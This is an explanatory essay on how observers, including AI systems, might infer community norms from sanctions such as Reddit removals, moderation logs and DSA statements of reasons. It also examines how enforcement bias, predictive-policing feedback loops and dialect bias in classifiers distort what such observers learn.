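| Meso (one group) | The 1% that the group's classifiers favoured removing most, relative to the others | 21 | Jokes, personal anecdotes, comments that only say thanks |
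| Micro (one community) | The 1% chosen the same way for a single community | 15 | High-school science theories in r/askscience |

At each scale, software sorted the comments into topics by the words they shared. Three researchers then read ten comments from each topic and described the norm the comments broke. They couldn't identify a norm for 32 of the 100 topics.

The other macro norms prohibited misogynistic slurs, pornographic links, attacks on Reddit, telling people they are too sensitive, and political views about Donald Trump that were unwelcome in the particular community. Comments that only expressed thanks broke narrower norms in two groups of communities, perhaps because they add nothing for other readers. In a group of 22 communities that included r/science and r/AskHistorians, moderators removed jokes and personal reactions.

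### Predictions and actual removals

The norms in the table come from classifiers' predictions, so a community may seem to forbid a kind of comment that nobody has posted there. This is probably a minor problem for the macro norms, since 96 classifiers are unlikely to make the same mistake about an obvious insult. A follow-up, *Hybrid Approaches to Detect Comments Violating Macro Norms on Reddit* (2019), also reports eight macro norms but gives the threshold as 85 classifiers.

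The meso and micro norms are less certain. Taking the top 1% always produces about 28,000 comments, even for a group with no norms of its own, and some of these are probably classifier errors. One supposed norm forbids excessive hedging in a group of 43 communities as different as r/politics and r/depression. I doubt many moderators there would recognise it.

The method can also make a norm look less widespread than it is. Hostility towards Muslims and immigrants counted as a violation only in a group of three communities, and Chandrasekharan and colleagues conclude that most of Reddit has no norm against it. But their example, a remark about a country importing "rubbish", contains no slur, so the classifiers for other communities may have failed to recognise it as hostile.

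### Removals that cite a rule

A removal is much easier to interpret when the moderator names the rule. For *Detecting Community Sensitive Norm Violations in Online Conversations*, Park, Mendelsohn and colleagues (2021) collected moderators' replies to removed comments and kept those that gave a rule's number or exact text. They recovered about 20,000 of the removed comments from an archive and matched them with 32,000 comments that moderators left up in the same discussions. The data covers 3,234 communities and almost 25,000 written rules.

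Park and colleagues sorted the rules into nine types, such as incivility, spam and format, and trained models to detect violations of each type. Their best model had an average F1 score of 78.6%. Software for detecting toxic language missed 42% of the violations because many of them were not toxic.

Telling the model which community a comment came from improved its results the most. In a community for the game World of Warcraft Classic, a moderator cited the civility rule when removing a comment that called someone a "stupid idiot". A model given only the comment classified it as harassment, but the community had no separate rule against harassment. The model that was also given the community's name chose incivility. The surrounding conversation can matter too. The model classified a link to a shop as a formatting violation, but changed this to spam when given an earlier comment in which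 the same user asked where to buy the product.

These models can't discover unwritten norms, because the researchers included only removals that cited a written rule. They also can't show that a rule has lapsed. Park and colleagues report that most rules go unenforced in practice, but their data has fewer than two removals per rule on average. With so few, many of the rules that moderators enforce would have no removals in the data.

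### Written rules, enforced norms and members' opinions

According to Chandrasekharan and colleagues, most of the norms they found were not in the communities' written rules. Moderators of r/AskReddit, for example, removed comments that used Wikipedia links as support, although no rule forbade this. Moderators of r/askscience, by contrast, enforced a written rule against personal anecdotes. In *Reddit Rules! Characterizing an Ecosystem of Governance*, Fiesler, Jiang and colleagues (2018) studied the rules of 100,000 communities and found that they depend on the community but also share features across the site. About half of all communities had no written rules, so a newcomer there could learn the norms only from other members or from what moderators removed.

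In *Decoding the Rule Book*, Kim, Beniwal and colleagues (2025) tested how well the written rules predict removals. They used the removed comments from the 2018 study to compare ChatGPT with BERT, an older language model that they trained on each community's removals. The table gives F1 scores.

| Model | Average of 97 communities | r/fantasyfootball | r/Games |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, trained on the community's removals | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
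| ChatGPT, given the community's name | 0.70 | 0.32 | 0.57 |
| ChatGPT, given its written rules | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.70 |

The rules helped in the two communities with unusual norms but not on average. Kim and colleagues suggest that most violations are things like insults and spam, which ChatGPT already recognises, and that written rules often don't show how moderators apply them. However, the comparison is somewhat unfair to the rules, because the researchers probably collected them years after the removals and the two prompts asked ChatGPT different questions. One asked whether moderators would remove the comment, and the other asked whether the rules prohibited it.

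To find out what moderators object to, Kim and colleagues also trained a model that scores individual words and phrases. In r/fantasyfootball, phrases such as "should I use" predicted removal. The community has a rule against starting threads about one's own team, but the data doesn't show which thread a comment came from. An observer could easily infer a ban on asking for advice when moderators only want people to ask for it in the right thread.

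The word "mod", short for moderator, had high scores in many communities. The researchers had ChatGPT and Claude generate 50 neutral comments containing it, and 16 of 60 classifiers predicted that moderators would remove all of them, though the artificial wording may have contributed to this. They also report that in 16% of communities, moderators had removed more than 90% of comments with the word. If they calculated the removal rates from their training data, these are much higher than the true rates, because moderators had removed half the comments in that data, compared with about 5% on Reddit. A 90% removal rate in the training data corresponds to about 32% on Reddit.

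Another flaw in their data is that the removed comments cover ten months, while the surviving ones come only from October and November 2016. A topic that first came up in January 2017 would appear only among the removed comments, so it would look forbidden everywhere.

None of these studies asked members whether they agreed with the norms, so the results describe what moderators enforce, which may differ from what members support. For example, moderators have a personal interest in the norm against criticising them, and the members who break it are often complaining about how moderators use their power. Surveys of members exist, but Kim and colleagues note that they focus on what communities have in common rather than on fine differences in what each one allows.

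### Violations nobody removes and comments nobody writes

Moderators don't see every comment, so some of the surviving ones break norms. Suppose a community has 10,000 comments, of which moderators remove 500, and 400 of the 10,000 contain insults. If moderators remove 100 of the insults, insults make up 20% of removed comments and about 3% of surviving ones, and a classifier can easily learn the norm. If they remove only 20, insults make up 4% of both groups, and the classifier can't learn the norm from that difference. More generally, an offence appears acceptable if moderators remove it no more often than the average comment. The inferred norms are therefore biased towards offences that are easy to spot or that other members report.

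*Measuring the Prevalence of Anti-Social Behavior in Online Communities* (2022) estimates how many comments break the eight macro norms, whether or not a moderator has removed them. The study leaves out local norms. The same approach would be harder to apply to them because the people judging the comments would have to know each community well.

Other violations are missing from the removal records because people know the norm and follow it. Chandrasekharan and colleagues call such norms "passive norms". If nobody has posted a spoiler in a community for a television show, its classifier may not flag a spoiler as a violation. The restaurant where everyone tips poses the same problem. An observer can therefore learn most from removals about norms that people don't know or don't accept, and least about those that everyone has learned.

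Members may also keep quiet about opinions that no moderator would remove. *Mapping the Spiral of Silence* (2025) studies opinions that members haven't posted, and that removal records therefore can't contain, by asking members about them directly. The paper also cites earlier research in which people were more willing to join a moderated political forum than an unmoderated one, so moderation can encourage participation as well as discourage it.

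### Filters and moderators who disagree

Software carries out many removals. A popular bot called AutoModerator removes comments that contain words from a list, and it makes crude mistakes. In one community, it removed a comment containing the word "entrenched" because a filter for transgender topics searched for "tren". An observer that treated these mistakes as deliberate sanctions would infer norms that no moderator holds.

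In *The Gray Area*, Alipour, Phadke and colleagues (2026) studied 4.3 million decisions to remove or approve content in 24 communities that publish their moderation logs. Bots made 44% of the decisions. About one decision in seven belonged to a disputed case, in which at least two moderators, human or automated, made conflicting decisions. In 87% of disputed cases, a bot acted first and a human made the final decision, usually restoring what the bot had removed.

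The 2018 study couldn't distinguish removals by bots from removals by human moderators. It also checked each comment only once, so it would have recorded a comment as removed even if a moderator restored it two days later. A full log shows such corrections, but a bot's mistake is corrected only if a human reviews it. Unreviewed mistakes stay in the record and look like evidence of a norm.

Human moderators also disagree with each other. When one reversed another's decision, the second had been a moderator for 51 days longer on average. Trolling made up almost 10% of disputed cases but 5% of undisputed ones, while disputes about format were rare. An observer can therefore be more confident about a norm on comment length than about one on trolling, where the outcome may depend on which moderator handles the case.

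Logs also record approvals, which most removal data lacks. When a moderator approves a comment, someone with the power to remove it has looked at it and decided not to. This is better evidence that the comment is allowed than the fact alone that it hasn't been removed. Similarly, an onlooker's silence is stronger evidence that leaving a tray on the table is allowed when the onlooker clearly saw the tray left there.

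Language models did poorly on the disputed cases. Alipour and colleagues gave six models a community's name, description and rules, and asked whether moderators would approve or remove a comment. The best model's F1 score was 0.61 on undisputed cases and about 0.51 on cases where humans had disagreed, which is roughly what tossing a coin would achieve. *VASTU* (2026) similarly reports that language models struggle to recognise what online communities value. Some of the disputed cases may have no right answer, so a low score on them doesn't necessarily mean that a model has misunderstood the community.

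### Missing reasons and lost data

Moderators rarely explain their decisions. In the logs that Alipour and colleagues studied, only 594,000 of 3.7 million comments (16%) came with a reason that the researchers could interpret. Almost 40% of the comments were in the log because moderators had put the whole conversation under review. If a moderator clears an entire discussion about guns because a few people are fighting, harmless comments disappear too, and guns will look like a forbidden subject. "Talking about guns" is one of the meso norms in the 2018 study. Its researchers had excluded replies to deleted comments, but this wouldn't catch every comment in a cleared discussion.

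Researchers can also lose access to the removed text. Park and colleagues found another 21,000 removals that cited a rule, but the archive had no copy of the comments. If many were missing because a filter had removed them within seconds, the remaining data under-represents the norms that filters enforce. The 24 communities with public logs are also a biased sample, because they volunteered to publish and most deal with politics or other controversial subjects. Removal rates may differ between social groups, and the record doesn't show whether the groups behaved differently.

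Under Article 40 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, the largest platforms must let qualified researchers use data that is already public. *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* (Marsh and Seiling, 2026) describes a €120 million fine that the European Commission imposed on X, in part for failing to do this. X had approved just under 5% of researchers' requests, according to *Digital Services Act*, an article on the German news site netzpolitik.org. Since October 2025, researchers who meet further conditions have also been able to apply for data that isn't public, which could in principle include removed posts. Reddit came under the rules for the largest platforms in August 2026, according to Peers's (2026) guide to the law, also titled *Digital Services Act*.

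### The EU's database of reasons

The DSA also requires online platforms to give a "statement of reasons" when they restrict content, and to send it to the public DSA Transparency Database. Each statement has up to 35 attributes, including the category of the violation, whether the platform relied on the law or on its own terms, and whether software made the decision. The statements must exclude personal data and describe the decision without reproducing the post.

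In early September 2026, the European Commission counted 3.8 billion statements in the DSA Transparency Database from the previous 180 days, or about 21 million a day. Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci (2023) analysed 353 million from the eight largest social media platforms in the database's first 100 days. Most current statements have little to do with how people talk to each other. *EU · DSA Transparency Database · Monthly · 2023*, an independent compilation of the figures, reports that marketplaces dominate and that Google Shopping alone has delisted hundreds of millions of products in a month. An observer who counted all the statements together would mostly learn about rules for selling things.

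In principle, the database includes the reasons missing from Reddit's removal records, but it omits the removed posts themselves. It also has no record of posts that platforms left up, so an observer can't compare sanctioned with unsanctioned conduct. For example, an observer can calculate what share of a platform's removals concerned hate speech, but not how likely the platform is to remove hate speech.

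The stated reasons are often vague or unreliable. *When Transparency Falls Short* (2026) summarises earlier research finding that social media platforms formally comply but leave out many optional details, and that their entries conflict with their own transparency reports. *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (2025) notes, for example, that Facebook and Instagram said publicly that they relied heavily on fully automated moderation but recorded no fully automated decisions in the database. An observer who trusted the database would conclude that a person was involved in each of those removals.

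*Record Sufficiency* (2026) examines what a record must preserve for others to understand a decision later. It applies ten questions to 25 real statements, one per platform. A language model coded the statements, and the author checked the coding. Only five of the 25 statements contained a "no" for the attribute on illegality. A clear answer on illegality would help an observer separate a platform's own norms from the law.

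*Towards More Granular Reasoning* (2026) suggests that platforms may use the catch-all category partly because the database is badly designed. The study used language models to match the database's categories with platforms' terms and conditions. Many terms fitted several categories, and the fit varied by type of service. This evidence is tentative because the models agreed only modestly with the one person who checked the matches. If it is right, two platforms could report different categories while enforcing the same norm.

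### Norms in open-source projects

Open-source software projects keep records of another kind of sanction, in which maintainers reject code changes proposed by outsiders. Savarimuthu, who helped to develop PNI, has worked with colleagues on mining norms from these projects. Savarimuthu and Dam (2014), in *Towards mining norms in open source software repositories*, measured compliance with norms in three Java projects and proposed an architecture for extracting norms. Dam, Savarimuthu and colleagues (2015), in *Mining software repositories for social norms*, studied violations of coding conventions in JEdit, Argo UML and Glassfish, and traced how norms developed in the Python programming language community. They point out that evidence of norms is scattered across emails, discussions, bug reports and the code itself.

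Avery, Dam and colleagues (2016), in *Externalization of Software Behavior by the Mining of Norms*, were concerned that open-source communities often fail to write down what they know, so they built a tool that extracts norms from bug reports. People can use it to learn what a community expects without having followed its conversations. Some of these expectations concern the software rather than its developers. For example, a complaint that a program loses data shows how the program should behave, but it isn't necessarily a sanction against anyone.

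Rejected changes are more like removed comments and have similar weaknesses as evidence. A maintainer may reject code because it doesn't work or because somebody else has already fixed the problem, and neither reason implies that the contributor broke a norm. But an observer has two advantages here. Software can check all the accepted code for violations of a convention, which would help the observer estimate how strictly maintainers enforce it. Contributors also often revise a rejected change and resubmit it. If the contributor adds only a test and the maintainer then accepts the change, this suggests an obligation to include tests.

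## Whether norms learned from enforcement inherit its injustice

Suppose a town forbids loitering in its main square. People from the east side and the west side loiter equally often, but the police fine east-siders 30% of the time and west-siders 6%. An observer that learns the rule from these fines could confuse the bylaw as written, the rule the police enforce, the rule residents endorse, and the rule that would be just. The bylaw applies to everyone, but the police enforce it mainly against east-siders. Residents may endorse a narrower rule, such as a ban on blocking doorways. Records of fines or opinions alone cannot establish which rule would be just.

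Members of a society may also disagree about which norms they endorse. In *Whose Judgments Count?* (2026), people from different groups judged identical online comments. The predicted probability of asking for a comment's removal was 39% for Asian participants, 35% for Black participants and 33% for Hispanic participants. Women asked for removal more often than men, although they didn't find the comments more toxic. An observer that surveys members will therefore infer different norms depending on whom it asks.

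### What an observer infers from unequal fines

Suppose east-siders and west-siders in a town each commit 100 loitering violations in total, but east-siders get 30 fines and west-siders get six. An observer that sees only the fines will find that 83% went to east-siders and may conclude that they loiter five times as often as west-siders. To avoid this mistake, it must also count the violations that nobody punished.

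Suppose the observer counts unpunished loitering, knows which side of town each person comes from, and assumes that 1% of permitted acts are fined by mistake. If it learns from the east-siders that 30% of violations lead to a fine and expects the same rate for west-siders, the west-siders' record divides the odds that the ban covers them by almost 200,000, and the observer would conclude that they may loiter. If it allows for a 6% rate among west-siders, the same record multiplies those odds by about 360. The observer can then infer that one ban covers everybody and that the police enforce it unequally.

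An observer without information about the groups sees 36 fines for 200 violations, or 18%. Deleting the group from its data would make it treat both groups alike when deciding whom to report, but only if both groups loiter in the same way.

Suppose instead that east-siders do 80% of their loitering at the bus shelter and the rest on the café steps, while west-siders do the reverse. The officers still choose whom to fine by group and don't care about the place. With 1,000 violations by each group, the record would look like this:

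| Place | Violations by east-siders | Violations by west-siders | Fines | Share fined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bus shelter | 800 | 200 | 252 | 25.2% |
| Café steps | 200 | 800 | 108 | 10.8% |

The observer would infer that loitering is a more serious offence at the bus shelter than at the café. If it reported people at these rates, it would report about 22% of east-siders' violations and 14% of west-siders'. If it instead reported every act that drew more fines than average, it would report all loitering at the shelter and none at the café, which would cover 80% of east-siders' violations and 20% of west-siders'. Because its rule would mention only places, it might look neutral to anyone who didn't know who waits at the shelter.

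Keeping each person's group in the data would prevent this error. The observer would see that the police fine east-siders at 30% and west-siders at 6% in both places, so the place doesn't affect the rate. It could then ignore the group when deciding whom to report.

Designers have nevertheless offered the absence of race data as a safeguard. PredPol is a program that predicts where crimes will occur so that police can patrol there. The Markup (2021) reports that the program uses no race data, and that the company says this rules out the civil rights violations seen with other predictive models. However, neighbourhood and dialect can both act as proxies for race. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) describes earlier research in which language models expressed fairly positive stereotypes of African Americans when a text mentioned race, but judged people negatively when only their dialect suggested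 it.

### When enforcement produces its own evidence

Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, tested PredPol's published algorithm on drug crime in Oakland, California. To estimate drug use without police data, they combined a national health survey with a simulated population that matched the city's demographics. They estimated that drug use was spread fairly evenly across Oakland, but drug arrests were about 200 times as common in two largely non-white, low-income areas as elsewhere.

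They then ran the algorithm on the police records for every day of 2011. It would have targeted Black residents for extra policing at about twice the rate of white residents, although the two groups' estimated rates of drug use were similar. They also simulated what would happen if officers found 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them and those crimes were added to its data. The algorithm assigned an increasingly high probability to crime being concentrated in the places it had already chosen.

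The Markup points out that the study didn't use actual predictions, so it shows what the algorithm would have recommended rather than what any police force did with it. The estimates also place drug use near people's homes. The Human Rights Data Analysis Group defends this in its *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, noting that roughly 65% of the drug-related incidents concerned possession. It adds that the feedback result doesn't depend on the estimates. However, the result does depend on the assumed extra 20%.

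*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) explains the loop with an urn of red and black balls, one colour for each of two neighbourhoods. Every day, the police draw a ball and send their only officer to the matching neighbourhood. They return the ball and, if the officer finds a crime, add another of the same colour. Crime in the other neighbourhood adds no ball, because no officer is there to find it.

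If crime is equally common in both neighbourhoods, the share of patrols each receives in the model settles at a value that depends on the starting allocation and on chance, so the police never learn that the neighbourhoods are alike. If officers find crime on 10% of visits to one and 11% of visits to the other, all the patrols eventually go to the second. In a test that used estimated rates of drug use to compare the two busiest areas of Oakland, the busiest should have received 56.7% of the patrols, but its share approached 100%. Including crimes reported by residents reduces the error, because these reports don't depend on where officers are, but doesn't remove it.

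The researchers correct for this by discarding some of the crimes that patrols find. If officers go to one neighbourhood 90% of the time, the police keep only 10% of the crimes discovered there and 90% of those from the other. In simulations, this brought both the urn and PredPol's algorithm close to the true shares.

This corrects for where officers look but not for whom they punish. In the town square, officers might watch both groups equally and still fine east-siders at a rate of 30% and the other group at 6%. The correction would then have nothing to adjust, and 83% of the recorded loitering would still be by east-siders. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that their solution may fail if recorded crime doesn't follow true crime rates.

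Both studies are about predicting crime rather than identifying norms, but agents in the Classifier Norm Model also add to the record they learn from. If such an agent watched east-siders more closely, the record would contain more sanctions against them.

### Whose speech looks like a violation

A moderation system often learns from posts that paid annotators have labelled offensive or acceptable, and these annotators may not know the norms of the community they judge. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) studied two widely used collections of labelled tweets, of about 25,000 and 100,000 tweets. A classifier trained on the smaller collection wrongly labelled 46% of the inoffensive tweets in African American English as offensive, compared with 9% of those in white-aligned English. A classifier trained on the larger collection wrongly labelled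 26% of tweets in African American English as abusive, compared with 4.5% in white-aligned English.

The researchers then asked new annotators to rate 1,351 tweets. Some of them saw the likely dialect of each tweet, with instructions to treat it as a clue to the writer's race. When rating whether a tweet could offend anyone, on a scale from 0 to 1, they gave tweets in African American English an average of 0.44, compared with 0.55 from annotators without this information. Part of the apparent offence therefore came from the annotators' unfamiliarity with how the writers use words, though some annotators may have lowered their ratings to avoid seeming prejudiced.

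Newer classifiers have related problems. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) sent more than five million queries to five commercial moderation services. The services often relied on words for group identities, such as "black", to predict hate speech. They too often flagged slurs that the targeted groups had reclaimed and replies that opposed hate speech, and they missed hateful messages written in coded language. OpenAI's and Amazon's services did slightly better than the others.

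More capable systems may widen the gap between communities. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, tested five open systems in 11 languages. In 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language, the system was worse than native speakers at separating harmful messages from harmless ones that looked similar. More capable systems did better in nine languages but remained near chance in Arabic and in Hindi written with the Latin alphabet. They also warn that the language a system understands worst can appear to be treated most fairly if researchers count only wrongful flags. For example, a system that flagged nothing in Arabic would never wrongly flag an Arabic speaker, but it would also fail to protect Arabic speakers from harmful messages.

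Bias can also enter before anyone builds a moderation system. Developers train language models with reward models, which predict how much people will like an answer. Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) found in *Rejected Dialects* that reward models matched human preferences 4% less accurately, on average, for African American Language than for White Mainstream English, and often scored the latter higher. A language model trained with such reward models might treat a dialect as a fault before it observes any sanctions.

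Differences in removal rates don't prove injustice, however. Haimson, Delmonaco and colleagues (2021), in *Disproportionate Removals and Differing Content Moderation Experiences*, surveyed social media users about their removed posts. According to a summary in *Experiences of Censorship on TikTok Across Marginalised Identities* (2024), conservative, Black and trans users all reported high levels of removal. The conservatives' posts had often broken policies on hate speech or misinformation, whereas Black and trans users had lost posts about their experiences as members of marginalised groups, even though those posts followed the policies.

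An observer with only the removal rates couldn't tell these cases apart. It would also need the posts and the written policies, but the survey relied on users' own accounts of what they had lost. The removals may not reflect the moderators' views alone. The TikTok study describes campaigns to silence marginalised creators by reporting them, so a record of removals may partly show who complains most.

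### Why the written rule is not a simple substitute

An AI system in the town could ignore past fines, detect loitering and apply the bylaw to everyone. *Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, 2023) found that this kind of procedure reaches different judgements from people even where prejudice is unlikely to explain the difference.

The researchers invented four rules: a dress code, a school meal policy, a code for dogs in apartments and guidelines for online comments. Each rule prohibited three features, such as high sugar content in a meal. For each rule, they collected 2,000 images or short texts. Twenty people who had not seen the rule said whether each feature was present in each item, and the researchers counted any "yes" as a violation. Another 20 read the rule and judged whether each item broke it.

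The factual answers implied more violations than people found when they judged directly, though logically the two methods should agree. The average difference was 15 to 20 percentage points for meals and dogs and less than eight points for clothing and comments. Models trained on the factual answers were also harsher than people. Training on those answers reduced accuracy about as much as discarding 50 to 95% of the training data.

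Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt because a wrong verdict could harm somebody. All the participants came from one online marketplace and judged fictional rules, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere. But the result means a gap between a written rule and its enforcement isn't necessarily unjust. In the town, officers may be right to overlook somebody who has sat down for a moment, but it would be unjust for them to give west-siders the benefit of the doubt much more often than east-siders.

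A system trained on past verdicts would learn this leniency, along with any bias in how officers distribute it. The researchers recommend collecting new judgements under conditions designed to limit bias, though they concede that this would cost much more than using existing records.

### Agents that put the worst-off first

Even if a society enforced its norms evenly, the norms themselves could be unjust. In *Operationalising Rawlsian Ethics for Fairness in Norm-Learning Agents*, Woodgate, Marshall and Ajmeri (2025) argue that norms that emerge among self-interested agents may exploit some for the benefit of others. An agent that learns from existing behaviour can perpetuate these norms, because how agents behave doesn't establish how they ought to behave. Woodgate and colleagues apply this criticism to several earlier methods, including Oldenburg and Tan's.

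Their alternative, RAWL·E, uses the philosopher John Rawls's maximin principle, which is to make the worst-off as well off as possible. In their simulations, four agents gather berries to survive and can throw them to one another. In one version, each agent can pick only from its own allotment, and some allotments grow more than others. A RAWL·E agent sanctions itself in a way that no other agent can see. It gives itself 0.4 points when its action raises the lowest level of well-being in the group, and subtracts 0.4 when it could have done so but didn't.

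The researchers compared RAWL·E agents with ordinary learners over 2,000 runs. These are the averages for the version with allotments:

| Measure | Ordinary learners | RAWL·E agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest well-being of any agent | 7.18 | 10.82 |
| Total well-being | 51.50 | 59.80 |
| Inequality of well-being (0 is perfect equality) | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Time steps survived, out of 50 | 47.36 | 48.19 |

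Well-being here is roughly how long an agent could survive on its health and berries. The RAWL·E agents were more likely to develop sharing norms, such as throwing a berry to a struggling neighbour when they were healthy and had berries to spare. The ordinary learners also earned points for throwing berries, so the improvement didn't come merely from rewarding generosity.

However, all four agents used the same principle and could observe everyone's well-being, and none joined a society that already had an unjust norm. The experiment therefore shows that designers can help fairer norms emerge, but not that a newcomer could identify or change an unfair one.

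### Should a system follow the rule it has learned?

Suppose the town installs an AI system that watches the square and alerts the police to loiterers. One view is that the system should follow the pattern of enforcement it has observed, because its designers have no authority to replace a society's rules and their own idea of fairness may be no better. Practice can also include useful exceptions that the bylaw omits, such as tolerance for people waiting for a bus. Proponents of having AI systems learn norms from the communities they enter similarly distrust fixed lists of norms, but they also want human oversight.

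In the square, this answer would have the system report east-siders five times as often as west-siders for the same conduct. The argument from authority doesn't justify that, because the council banned loitering by anyone, and nobody authorised the officers to apply the ban mainly to one side of town. The argument does count against designers inventing their own rule. It also gives them a reason to hesitate before enforcing the bylaw fully, since 200 violations would then lead to 200 fines instead of 36, which the council may never have intended.

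Another view is that enforcement is evidence of who has power, so a system should check what it learns against rights or a principle of fairness before acting on it, as Woodgate and colleagues' agents do with maximin. Requiring equal treatment would rule out fining one group for 30% of its violations and the other for 6%, but it wouldn't determine the right rate. Fining both groups at 6% would produce 12 fines for every 200 violations, and fining both at 30% would produce 60.

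Maximin seems to favour the lower rate if the worst-off are the people who get fined. But a wheelchair user who can't get through the crowd at the bus shelter may be worse off still. Somebody has to decide whose well-being counts and how to measure it, and Woodgate and colleagues accept that people often disagree about ethical principles. The objection about the designers' authority therefore applies again, though with less force if the filter comes from a law the town already accepts, such as a guarantee of equal treatment.

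The remaining answer is for a system to identify norms without adopting them. Savarimuthu's architecture already allows this, since it stores the norms an agent has inferred for a group separately from the agent's own. The system in the square could record that the bylaw covers everyone, that the police fine the two groups at different rates and that residents disagree about the rule, without treating any of these records as an instruction to act.

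This is a good way to learn about norms, but the system still needs a principle, a law or a person to decide whether it should call the police or stay silent. Even accurate information can do harm. If an assistant warns east-siders about the fines and they stop using the square, the disparity will disappear from the police records because one group has given up a public place.

Defenders of this answer can reply that people must know about a norm before they can challenge it. This knowledge is especially important when enforcement is selective, because an individual appeal may be useless. An east-sider who loitered did break the bylaw, so the fine is correct when an official considers it alone. To show that it was unfair, the east-sider would need evidence that west-siders loitered without being punished.

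Appeals work better against mistaken sanctions, such as the removal of a post that followed the platform's policies. An observer should stop counting a sanction as evidence of a norm once an appeal overturns it. But it shouldn't treat the lack of an appeal as agreement, because some people expect to lose or don't know how to appeal.

People can also contest the rule itself. *Study* (Hindi, 2024), a University of Michigan news article, describes a case before the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions. Instagram, which Meta owns, had removed posts in which two trans users appeared without shirts, and in 2022 the board invited public comments. People whose own posts were not under review could therefore say how the policy affected them.

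In the town, the system could support such a challenge by publishing how many violations it detected from each group and how many it reported, but only if its designers had kept the information about group membership.
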